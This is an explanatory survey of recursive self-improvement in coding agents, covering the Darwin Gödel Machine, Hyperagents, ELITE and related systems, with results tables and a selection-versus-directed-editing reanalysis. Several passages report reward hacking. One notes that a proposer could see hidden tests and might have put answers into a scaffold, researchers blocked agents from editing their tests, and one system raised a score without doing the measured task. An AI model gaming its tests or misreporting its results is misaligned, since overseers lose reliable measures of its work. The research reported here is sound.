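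Programs could alter parts of their own code before language models existed. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which stored its rules of thumb for solving problems as pieces of Lisp code that it could change and test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats Schmidhuber's 1987 objection that EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who judged the results and removed unproductive rules. The Self-Taught Optimizer, from 2023, began with a short program that prompted a language model for better versions of other programs and kept the best one. The program then did the same with its own code. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, from 2025, solved ordinary programming tasks and also edited its own codebase, all of which was open to change. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) reports that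 the agent's score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on a sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves each problem by editing the project's code until hidden tests pass.

### Installing a change

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) explains that Gödel Agent, from 2024, changes its code while it is running. Python makes this fairly easy. A Python function is an object in the interpreter's memory, and a name points to it. A running program can create a new function and attach the old name to it, so later calls run the new version. The machine code doesn't change, so the protections in modern operating systems don't block the update. The agent can use the new code immediately without losing its place in the task. But a bad patch may break the code the agent would need to repair it, and any patch disappears at the next restart unless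 the agent saves it to a file.

Live-SWE-agent adds tools in the middle of a programming task. For example, an agent that keeps searching a large project for every use of a function might write a small script to do the search and run it as a command. If the script fails, the agent can carry on without it. A tool like this helps with later tasks only if it is saved.

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits a copy of its files and launches the copy as a new agent. This is slower than editing the original directly, but it keeps the original intact and allows tests to run before anything depends on the new version. The precaution is worthwhile because only 51.3 per cent of the new agents in the machine's main experiment could still edit code properly.

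### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple agent. It had a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. A fixed outer program then repeated these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the original agent.
2. Give a separate model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed.
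3. Ask o1 to propose one new feature that would help with any project, and to describe it as a request to a programmer.
4. Have the parent carry out the request by editing its own code, which produces a child.
5. Give the child 10 tasks to check that it can still edit code, and discard it if it can't.
6. Score the child on 50 more tasks. On SWE-bench, add another 140 if it solves over 40 per cent of the first 60 and ranks in the archive's top two.
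7. Add the child to the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

In the second step, o1 also sees the hidden tests for the failed task, so its proposals could put test answers into the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of this.

The rule for choosing parents favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent's score is α, between 0 and 1, and it has n children that can edit code, its weight is:

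w = s(10(α − 0.5)) / (1 + n), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function s is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when x is 0. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. Suppose that the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working children | s | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 11% |
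| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 24% |

Agent C has the best score, but it has four children, so the program divides its weight by five and is more likely to choose B. If C had no children, its chance of being chosen would be 61 per cent. Even A, which performs poorly, has about a one in nine chance.

Keeping weak agents was useful. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, much as one route to the EQU function in Avida passed through a harmful mutation. Most of the features the machine added would be familiar to a programmer, such as viewing a file by line number and replacing a particular piece of text without rewriting the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task, record them, and use another model call to pick the best.

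### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. It roughly matched the strongest open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked, but scored below the best commercial ones. A run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Zhang and colleagues also ran the machine on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, where the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

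On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the score rose further, to 38.0 per cent. Some drop on the full benchmark is expected when a system picks the highest of many noisy scores. The SWE-bench figure has no such check, because Zhang and colleagues measured it on the same tasks they had used to choose the winner. However, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had never seen, so a good part of its improvement was real. The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

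Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They mainly compared the full system with two versions, one in which the original agent made every edit and one without an archive. They later added a third version, which always used the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
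| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive clearly matters, since without it the machine made almost no progress. The benefit of self-improvement is harder to judge. When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so at most about a third of the gain came from using improved agents as editors. The full run also cost more than twice as much as either of the two main comparison runs, which cost about $10,000 each. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Other researchers have since reanalysed the machine's logs to find out how much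 its editing improved.

The new scaffolds also helped some other models. Zhang and colleagues took the agent that had evolved on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and swapped in a different model:

| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The scaffold from the Polyglot run, which had evolved with o3-mini, transferred much less well. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but a gain of about one point is very weak evidence.

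All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their weights stayed frozen. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) put DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model from 2026, into the machine's original, unimproved scaffold. It solved 64.0 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench tasks. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but switching to a newer model seems to have raised the score more than two weeks of self-rewriting did.

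Scaffolds still matter with better models, though. When Ren and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 an established hand-built scaffold and let it evolve, its score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, rose from 71.7 to 83.3 per cent. Companies also use the approach. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax had its M2.7 model upgrade its own scaffold. The model found better settings and added a way to detect when it was stuck in a loop, which improved its results on the company's in-house tests by 30 per cent.

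### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the coincidence that its task and its self-improvement both consist of writing code, so practice at one may help with the other. Learning to write better poems would not teach an agent to edit its own software. The machine also cannot change the step in which o1 reads a failure and proposes a feature. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits in *Hyperagents*.

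A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including the meta agent itself. At the start, the task agent just makes a single call to a frozen model, and the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code. The meta agent can read the archive of earlier versions, their results and the number of iterations left. The system otherwise keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's loop of choosing parents, editing, testing and archiving.

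In one experiment, each system had 100 iterations to improve at two jobs at once, predicting whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper and writing reward code to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on making the robot walk forward, but in the final test they had to write reward code that would make it raise its body as high as possible. The best way to do that is to jump, which reward code for walking doesn't produce. The scores below are medians of five runs on tasks the agents had not seen.

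| System | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hand-built solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Part of the early gain in paper review, where the score rose from 0 to 0.710, came from learning the required answer format. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the starting agent scored zero because it didn't use that format. An agent that used it and guessed would get about half the answers right if acceptances and rejections were equally common. The hyperagents' advantage over the hand-built reviewer is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for their score runs from 0.590 to 0.750. There was no statistically significant difference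 between hyperagents and the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine. The main achievement is that hyperagents did about as well without anyone adapting them to each job.

Hyperagents had no advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, a coding benchmark where the skills being tested also help an agent rewrite its own code. Their score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's rose from 0.142 to 0.307.

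### Can skill at improving carry over?

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving things in general. They took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robots and gave them a new job, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent so that it could no longer improve itself, let it produce up to 50 new task agents, and measured how far the best of these beat the starting task agent on unseen solutions.

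| What the researchers carried over | Median gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| The task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent, which had never seen a grading task. When the researchers did the same with agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine, the gain was zero. This is probably the best evidence so far that such a system can get better at improving itself as well as at its tasks.

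One evolved meta agent wrote itself a tracker that recorded every generation's score and calculated whether recent versions were better than earlier ones. Another kept notes on what it had tried. One note records that generation 55 was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that a later version should combine the two. Tracking scores and keeping notes would help with almost any job, which may explain why they carried over.

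Some of the 0.620 gain comes from fixing the format, since the original task agent again used the wrong one and scored zero at grading. The advantage also shrank when the meta agents could keep editing themselves for 200 iterations. Those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those starting from scratch reached 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Experience seems to have helped the agents improve sooner more than it raised their final score.

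A hyperagent that started from a good hand-built grader had less room for improvement. After 200 iterations, it raised the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601.

Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. In their transfer test, an evolved meta agent did better than the first one. Acceleration would require each improvement in the meta agent to make the next one come sooner or be larger, over many rounds.

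Zhou tested a similar design on text-based games. One frozen model plays through a scaffold, rewrites the scaffold between rounds, and sometimes rewrites its strategy for rewriting. Progress rose by 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI and by 15.0 in MiniHack, but not at all in NetHack, which was too hard for the model. Zhou concludes that redesigning a scaffold cannot make up for what the model lacks, which fits the idea that frozen weights limit how far an agent can improve. Zhou also turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning during play but left it on during rewriting, so some of the gain may come from storing the results of that reasoning in code the model could use during play.

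In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to optimisation, the search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. Their top agent edits its own instructions and those of a second agent, which edits the code of an optimiser that learns from practice. Starting from a naive template, the system produced optimisers that beat the best human-designed ones on single-objective, constrained and multi-objective problems.

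### Reducing the cost of testing

Testing accounts for much of the expense. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. In 2026, several groups looked for ways to run fewer tests or none.

Ren and colleagues built ELITE, a system that evolves agents without running them on programming tasks. In each round, a model reads the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements, and the system builds each one into a separate copy of that agent. The model then compares the seven copies, decides which changes are useful and compatible, and writes one new agent that combines them. In one round, for example, one copy could read the complete output of a command, another reported whether the command had succeeded, and the combined agent did both. Automatic checks confirm that the new agent starts and can use its tools, but they don't measure how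 well it solves problems.

The researchers compared ELITE with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a variant that rates agents by how well their descendants perform. All three used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and started from the same scaffold. The scores are averages over three runs.

| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task tests during evolution | Hours | Cost |
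|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE came close to the two Gödel machines on SWE-bench Pro and did better than them on the other two benchmarks. The Gödel machines had used the 60 Pro tasks to guide their search, which gave them many chances to adapt to those tasks, and almost none of their gain carried over to the other benchmarks. A further experiment fits this explanation. When Ren and colleagues changed ELITE to test all seven children on Pro tasks and keep the highest scorer, its Pro score rose to 91.7 per cent, but its scores on the other two benchmarks fell to 70.0 and 62.0 per cent. They ran that version only once.

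The simple checks were essential. Without them, the average Pro score was 59.4 per cent, slightly below the starting agent's. Reading code is also an unreliable way to judge its quality. In one run, six of the first seven children scored between 76.7 and 83.3 per cent on Pro when the researchers tested them afterwards, but the seventh scored 3.3 per cent. The combined agent scored 81.7 per cent, so it avoided the seventh child's failure but didn't beat the best child. Two of the run's later updates made the agent worse, and ELITE had no way to detect this.

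Darzi and colleagues tried to predict the value of an edit before testing it. Their system first tests 96 edits and converts the text of each into eight numbers. It then fits a formula that predicts an edited agent's score from those numbers and the parent agent's score. At each later step, the model proposes eight edits and the system tests only the one with the highest predicted score.

The predictions were better than chance but not very accurate. Their rank correlation with the measured scores was between 0.18 and 0.34, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. With GPT-4o, the method reached 87.0 per cent on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, compared with 85.1 per cent for the Huxley method and 81.2 per cent for the starting agent. The 1.9-point lead over the Huxley method could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points.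 With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the two methods scored almost the same, at 86.6 and 86.5 per cent. The formula didn't save any testing either, because Darzi and colleagues gave every method the same number of tests, and the new method used most of its tests on the first 96 edits.

### Changing the training

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which agents change a model's weights. The model, from Nvidia's Nemotron family, has 30 billion weights. The agents worked on post-training, the further training that makes a text-predicting model good at particular tasks. Their goal was a high score in a public Nvidia competition made up of logic puzzles.

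The system ran for four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight identical coding agents started from the same copy of the training software, which people had prepared and checked. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data. The agents edited the code, started the training jobs, fixed failures and wrote up the results. A separate agent summarised the reports, and another used the summary to decide what to try in the next round.

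Shi and colleagues first gave the agents separate jobs, such as preparing data or running the training, and had them build on one another's unfinished work. This failed, and they think the reason was that errors and random variation accumulated until nobody could tell which change had helped.

The final model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 on 1 June 2026. No person intervened between the preparation of the software and the final submission. But the system used the competition's public scores to guide its search between rounds, so they are a less independent check than a test it had never used.

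In the later rounds, the system's internal test stopped being a reliable guide to competition performance. Some recipes raised the internal score to a record 0.93 or 0.94, largely by doing better on equation puzzles, but their competition scores stayed at 0.84 to 0.85. The planning agent responded by asking for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the competition score. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The reasoning is impressive, but the agent was already under fixed instructions to trust the competition score over the internal one and to watch the gap between them.

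The experiment shows that agents can improve a fairly large model's weights, but that model was separate from the agents and did not replace them. Every round also began from the original software and weights, so only the search plan and a record of findings carried over. Shi and colleagues have since run the system on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but they have no human entries to compare those results with.

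*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes a related system whose agent revises both its training runs and the tools it uses to diagnose them. People still approve its expensive or consequential steps.

### What the agents could not change

None of these systems redesigned its hardware, and people or fixed programs always controlled the final test. The systems differ mainly in how much of their own software they could rewrite.

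| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its problem-solving rules | The Lisp system, and the user's role as judge |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | The program that proposes improvements | Weights and tests |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Scaffold code | Weights, tests, and the rule of building on the best agent |
| Gödel Agent | Its running code | Weights and tests |
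| Live-SWE-agent | Its tools | Weights and tests |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold code | Weights, tests, parent choice, and the step that proposes features |
| Hyperagents | Scaffold code and the procedure that proposes changes | Weights, tests and parent choice |
| Zhou's system | Scaffold code and the strategy for rewriting it | Weights, tests, and the outer program |
| Yu and colleagues' system | Both agents' instructions and the optimiser's code | The agents' weights, the scoring rule and parent choice |
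| ELITE | Scaffold code | Weights, acceptance checks, and the routine for combining changes |
| Darzi and colleagues' system | The agent's instructions and problem-solving loop | Weights, tests, and the prediction formula once fitted |
| A-Evolve-Training | The search plan, and another model's training code, data and weights | The agents' own weights, the starting software, the planning agent's basic rules, and the tests |

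In a preliminary experiment, Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The agents could change the rule, but it is still unclear whether they can reliably beat a hand-written one. The researchers did not let the agents change the tests, partly to keep different runs comparable and partly to stop an agent from raising its score by altering the test. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports actual objective hacking, in which the system raised a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

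## Do these agents improve by editing well or by selection among many edits?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, most of the improvement probably came from selection among many edits that helped little on average. Experiments with newer models suggest that the edits can be good, but nobody has yet cleanly separated the effect of good editing from the effect of selection.

A rising best score can't show whether agents improve through good editing or through selection, because the best score in an archive never falls. If a system makes 80 edits that are each as likely to harm the agent as to help it, keeps the results and often builds on the highest scorers, its best score will still rise. An editor that made generally useful changes, regardless of which failure it had read about, could produce the same curve. So could directed variation, in which edits fix the faults that prompted them more often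 than expected by chance.

Zhang and colleagues assumed that each gain in coding skill would also make an agent better at editing itself. Their main evidence is that the best score was lower when the original agent made every edit. But the best score also depends on luck and on how many edits leave a working agent.

### Luria and Delbrück's fluctuation test

Biologists once had the same problem with bacteria. When the virus T1 attacks a culture of *E. coli*, nearly all the cells die, but a few survive and pass their resistance to their descendants. The survivors look the same whether contact with the virus made them resistant or random mutations did so before the virus arrived.

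In 1943, before anyone had shown that genes are made of DNA, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück found a way to answer a similar question about bacteria (Greenspan and Kukan, 2024, *Historical Highlight*). They grew many separate cultures, exposed them all to a virus and compared the numbers of survivors.

If the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of becoming resistant at the same moment, so the cultures should give similar counts. With an average of 10 survivors, most cultures would have between 4 and 16. If mutations instead arise while the culture grows, a cell that mutates ten divisions before the virus arrives leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that mutates at the last moment leaves one or two. Most cultures would then have few survivors, but a small number would have very many, which *Phenotypic delay in the evolution of bacterial antibiotic resistance*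 calls "jackpot" events. Luria and Delbrück also took repeated samples from a single culture to see how much the counts varied by chance. Counts from separate cultures varied far more, so the mutations had arisen before the virus was added.

Their answer holds for the bacteria they used. Greenspan and Kukan point out that another strain might have given results harder to interpret, because bacteria have other defences against viruses, which biologists discovered later. Some bacteria copy pieces of an invading virus's DNA into their own, a directed change that their descendants inherit.

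### The test applied to agents

He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, carried the idea over to the Darwin Gödel Machine's public logs. The machine usually picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random and bases the next edit on it. If the edits are undirected, the child should be no more likely to solve that task than any other task its parent failed. For each edit, He calculated:

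d = (1 if the child solves the task shown, 0 if not) − (the share of the parent's other failures that the child solves)

Suppose the parent failed 41 tasks, only one of which was shown for the edit, and the child solves 4 of the other 40. Then d is 0.9 if the child also solves the task shown, and −0.1 if it doesn't. Over many undirected edits, d should average close to zero.

The logs from six runs contain 145 edits that He could use. Only 12 repaired the failure that had prompted them, fewer than the 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3 per cent for these target failures and 11.6 per cent for the parents' other failures, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of −8.2 to +2.0 points. In the main SWE-bench run, none of 23 edits repaired its target. The test would have had an 89 per cent chance, by He's estimate, of detecting directed repair that added 8 points,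 so a large effect is unlikely.

This is less surprising because the machine asks for features that would help with any project, and the agent that writes the code is never shown the failure. Early in the main run, three different failures from two projects led to the same proposal, to let the editing tool change a range of lines instead of a whole file. A further check found no detectable effect of edits on other tasks in the same programming language or project.

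The designers did no better than the model at choosing what to improve. On SWE-bench, the machine sometimes bases an edit on a goal its designers wrote, such as avoiding empty answers, instead of on a failed task. These edits raised the score by an average of 0.34 points, compared with 0.33 for edits based on the model's own diagnosis.

### How selection turns weak edits into a rising score

A typical edit in the main SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change in score was +1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 7.2. With 39 edits, the standard error of the average is about 1.2 points, so the true average could easily be zero. But the changes vary widely, so selection can still raise scores by keeping the best edits.

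Plant and animal breeders estimate the effect of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, R is how far their offspring exceed it, and h² is the heritability, the fraction of the parents' advantage that the offspring inherit. When each offspring has a single parent, as here, the slope of a graph of offspring scores against parent scores estimates h². He found a slope of 0.65.

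Suppose the agents in an archive average 30 per cent and the system chooses parents that average 40 per cent. Then S is 10 points and R is 0.65 × 10, or 6.5 points, so the children should average 36.5 per cent. That is below their parents' recorded average, partly because some of the parents' lead was luck, but still well above the archive's old average, even if no edit was a good idea.

New edits then spread the scores out again. He estimates that about 6.4 points of the 7.2-point standard deviation reflects real differences between agents and that the rest comes from variation between repeated tests. If ten edits to one parent have that spread and an average effect of zero, then after allowing for luck, the child with the highest score will be about 9 points better than its parent on those tasks.

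He simulated all three SWE-bench runs with edits whose average effect was zero. Each simulation used the run's measured spread and the share of its edits that left a working agent.

| Run | Average change per edit | Standard deviation | Best score observed | Median best score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | +1.1 points | 7.2 points | 50% | 51% | 37 to 65% |
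| Original agent makes every edit | −0.7 | 6.9 | 39% | 44% | 31 to 59% |
| No archive | +0.1 | 3.3 | 23% | 24% | 23 to 27% |

The simulation shows that selection alone could have produced the full system's rise, but it is weaker evidence that selection did, because the simulated range is wide and He took the spread of the edits from the same logs. The match for the run without an archive means very little, since He assumed that its edits had no real effect. The model also doesn't explain why edits vary so much in one run and so little in another.

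The run without an archive kept every working edit, whether or not it improved the agent, so its score shows the effect of the edits without selection. The agent's best score in 80 attempts was 23.3 per cent. Under He's assumptions about noise and spread, it would probably have scored higher if the edits had added more than about half a point each.

### What self-editing did change

Agents that edited themselves were less likely to break than agents edited by the original agent. On SWE-bench, 49 per cent of self-edits produced a working agent, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the figures were 75 and 23 per cent.

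On SWE-bench, self-editing agents rose from 43 per cent in the first half of the runs to 55 per cent in the second, while the original agent fell from 42 to 23 per cent. The original agent seems to have had increasing trouble with descendants that no longer resembled it.

With more working agents, there are more candidates to select from. In simulations by He, where edits bring no improvement on average, the full system still finishes 7 points ahead of the version with a fixed editor. The simulation inputs for the two systems differ almost entirely in how many edits survive. The observed gap was 11 points, so much of the apparent compounding of skill may have been better survival. This effect is limited, because a system that starts with 43 per cent of its edits working can raise that share by a factor of only about 2.3.

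He found no sign that better agents made more valuable edits. Higher-scoring parents did not produce larger gains, and the average gain fell by 2.1 points every ten generations. This is hard to interpret because a good agent has fewer easy improvements left, so its gains could shrink even if its editing improved.

### When feedback does direct a repair

In his next experiments, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 180 reasoning questions by following three lines of written instructions. He then showed it one question it had failed, along with its own answer and the correct one, and it revised the instructions. This time the edits were directed, since they repaired the question shown in 14 of 27 cases, against 7.6 expected by chance.

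The revised instructions lowered the overall score by an average of 19.0 points. The editor often rewrote a line that had kept answers short and in the right format, so many later answers hit the length limit or used a format that the marking program rejected. Marking more leniently and raising the limit recovered about half of the loss.

The result was better when He planted faulty rules in the instructions, such as one to round every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. Each rule caused many failures, so one repair could fix many of them. The edits repaired the question shown 60.7 per cent of the time and the other failures 24.4 per cent of the time, and the score rose by an average of 5.4 points.

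Even then, the editor could respond to a failure without identifying its cause. Under another planted rule, the model had to write counts in words, so it answered "five" when the marking program required "5". In six of the twelve cases that He examined, the editor wrongly reported that the model had not followed the rule. None of the twelve edits removed the fault, and two stated the rule more firmly.

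A second study measured the overall effect on new questions and put the answer format where the editor couldn't change it. Showing Qwen a question's own failure, instead of a similar one, raised the repair rate for that question by 20.0 points. For another small model, Phi-4-mini, the increase was 6.7 points and could have been chance. Qwen's edits raised the score on new questions by 2.2 to 4.4 points when there was a planted fault, and lowered it by 0.2 to 1.0 points when there wasn't.

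This also works on faults that nobody planted. He also tested an agent that answered questions about a shop's database by writing short programs. It made systematic mistakes, such as comparing prices in dollars with prices in cents. When He told the editor which part of the software to change, its edits raised the score on new questions by 9.8 points. The editor would not normally have that help, so the result is better evidence of how much a good diagnosis helps than of how often a model makes one.

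Together, the experiments suggest that directed repair is possible but raises the general score only when many failures share a cause the editor can change. Accurate feedback may not always be necessary, since Melcer and colleagues found that a system for improving prompts did about as well with deliberately wrong feedback.

### What the reanalysis could miss

The test cannot detect an edit that helps with every task equally. If a better search tool repairs a fifth of all failures, the task shown has the same one-in-five chance as the rest, and d averages zero. He says this, and it happened with the shop agent, where a failure of the same type guided the repair as well as the target's own failure did, because both had the same cause. The Darwin Gödel Machine asks for general improvements, so the finding that its edits weren't directed doesn't show that they were useless. The evidence that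 they were useless is the small average change.

He's mathematical model of repair also helps estimate how large a directed effect to expect. About 17 per cent of failures in the main SWE-bench run had clear signs of a fault in the scaffold, such as an empty answer. Assume that edits can fix only these failures, and that the failures divide equally among ten causes. An editor that identifies the cause half the time, and whose repairs work half the time, would then improve the task it was shown by only about 4 percentage points more than the others. Even an advantage this small fits the logs poorly, because their confidence interval ends at +2.0. If both rates were 30 per cent, the advantage would be about 1.4 points, which is within the interval.

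The reanalysis also has only one author and covers one system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, with models from 2024. Only 23 of the 145 edits come from the main SWE-bench run, most of the Polyglot agents attempted just 10 tasks, and the machine evaluated each agent once. The controlled experiments used much smaller models than today's coding agents use. The results are good evidence about how the Darwin Gödel Machine worked in 2025, but much weaker evidence about how a similar system would work now.

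### Does editing skill improve?

The best evidence that these agents can improve by editing well is the transfer test in Hyperagents. Zhang and colleagues gave an unfamiliar job to evolved meta agents and to the original meta agent, and the evolved ones produced far better task agents. Both had 50 attempts and the same selection method, so selection alone cannot explain the difference.

The notes of one evolved meta agent also suggest that it attempted a directed repair. After one edit, its paper reviewer accepted 94 per cent of papers, and the reviewer's accuracy dropped to 52 per cent, from 61 per cent two generations earlier. The meta agent recorded that it had over-corrected, wrote explicit grounds for rejection and set a target of rejecting 55 to 65 per cent. The diagnosis was sensible, but one example cannot show that such diagnoses usually lead to repairs. The transfer test measured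 only the best of the 50 new agents, so the evolved meta agents might have made better edits, broken fewer agents, or both.

More direct evidence suggests that a current model's edits can be useful before any selection. In one run of Ren and colleagues' ELITE system, the first seven edited agents averaged at least 66 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, including one that failed almost completely, while the starting agent averaged 60.0 per cent. This was a single run, and the starting scaffold was so simple that it had obvious things to improve, but the edits clearly helped on average. The model proposed them after reading the agent's code, not in response to particular failures.

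### Rating whole lineages

If editing skill matters, a system should build on the agents that will have the best descendants, and these may not be the agents with the best scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested how well different ratings predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 would be no relationship. These figures give more weight to ratings based on more tests:

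| Rating | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Agent's own score, Self-Improving Coding Agent | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Record of the agent's lineage, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is partly named after the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades, groups of an ancestor and all its descendants. It rates each agent by the share of tests that its clade has passed. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its two children pass 3 of 10 each. A's clade has passed 12 of 30, or 40 per cent. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its children pass 6 and 8, so its clade has passed 18 of 30, or 60 per cent. The system would usually build on B. It chooses partly at random, so that agents whose clades have had few tests are sometimes chosen too.

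Wang and colleagues prove that if their system knew the true potential of every clade, which it can only estimate, it could make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine about whether to accept or reject a change. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable and that searching for proofs uses no resources.

With the same number of tests, the Huxley machine solved 56.7 per cent of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin machine solved 53.3 per cent, a difference of two tasks. A longer run gives better evidence of real improvement. Its final agent solved 40.1 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite tasks that the search had not used, compared with 34.8 per cent for the starting agent.

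The low correlations show that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do, but they don't show that some agents are better editors. A single agent's score rests on fewer tests than a clade's record, so it is noisier. Relatives also share code, so a useful tool can raise all their scores without making any of them better at editing. Age also matters, because the first agent is the ancestor of every later one and so always has the best descendant, however low its own score.

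### Comparing agents before editing them

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's search method and adds two kinds of edit that give the editor more evidence. One compares the same agent's work on two tasks to find a recurring weakness. The other compares agents from different lineages on the same task, so that an agent that failed can learn from one that succeeded. The editor reads what the successful agent did and adapts that method to the failed agent's code, rather than splicing the two agents' code together.

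Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a fitness landscape, a model that assigns a level of success to every possible design. An agent has L features, each right or wrong, and d of them are wrong. A task requires k particular features to be right, so the chance of solving it is roughly:

P = ((L − d)/L)ᵏ

If an agent has 100 features, 20 of them wrong, and each task needs five features, the agent solves 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of tasks. Correcting ten of the wrong features raises this to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent.

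A failed task shows only that at least one of its five features is wrong. If exactly one is wrong, an editor that picks a feature at random and can repair the wrong one half the time has a 10 per cent chance of success. If a second failure has the same cause and the two tasks share only two features, the editor has two candidates instead of five, and its chance rises to 25 per cent. Comparing the failures therefore helps without making the editor more skilful, provided that they do share a cause. Liu and colleagues assumed such an advantage in their simulations and worked out its consequences. When they set the advantage to zero, the new system did no better than the Huxley machine.

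The real experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model, and gave each system 24 edits and 200 task attempts.

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
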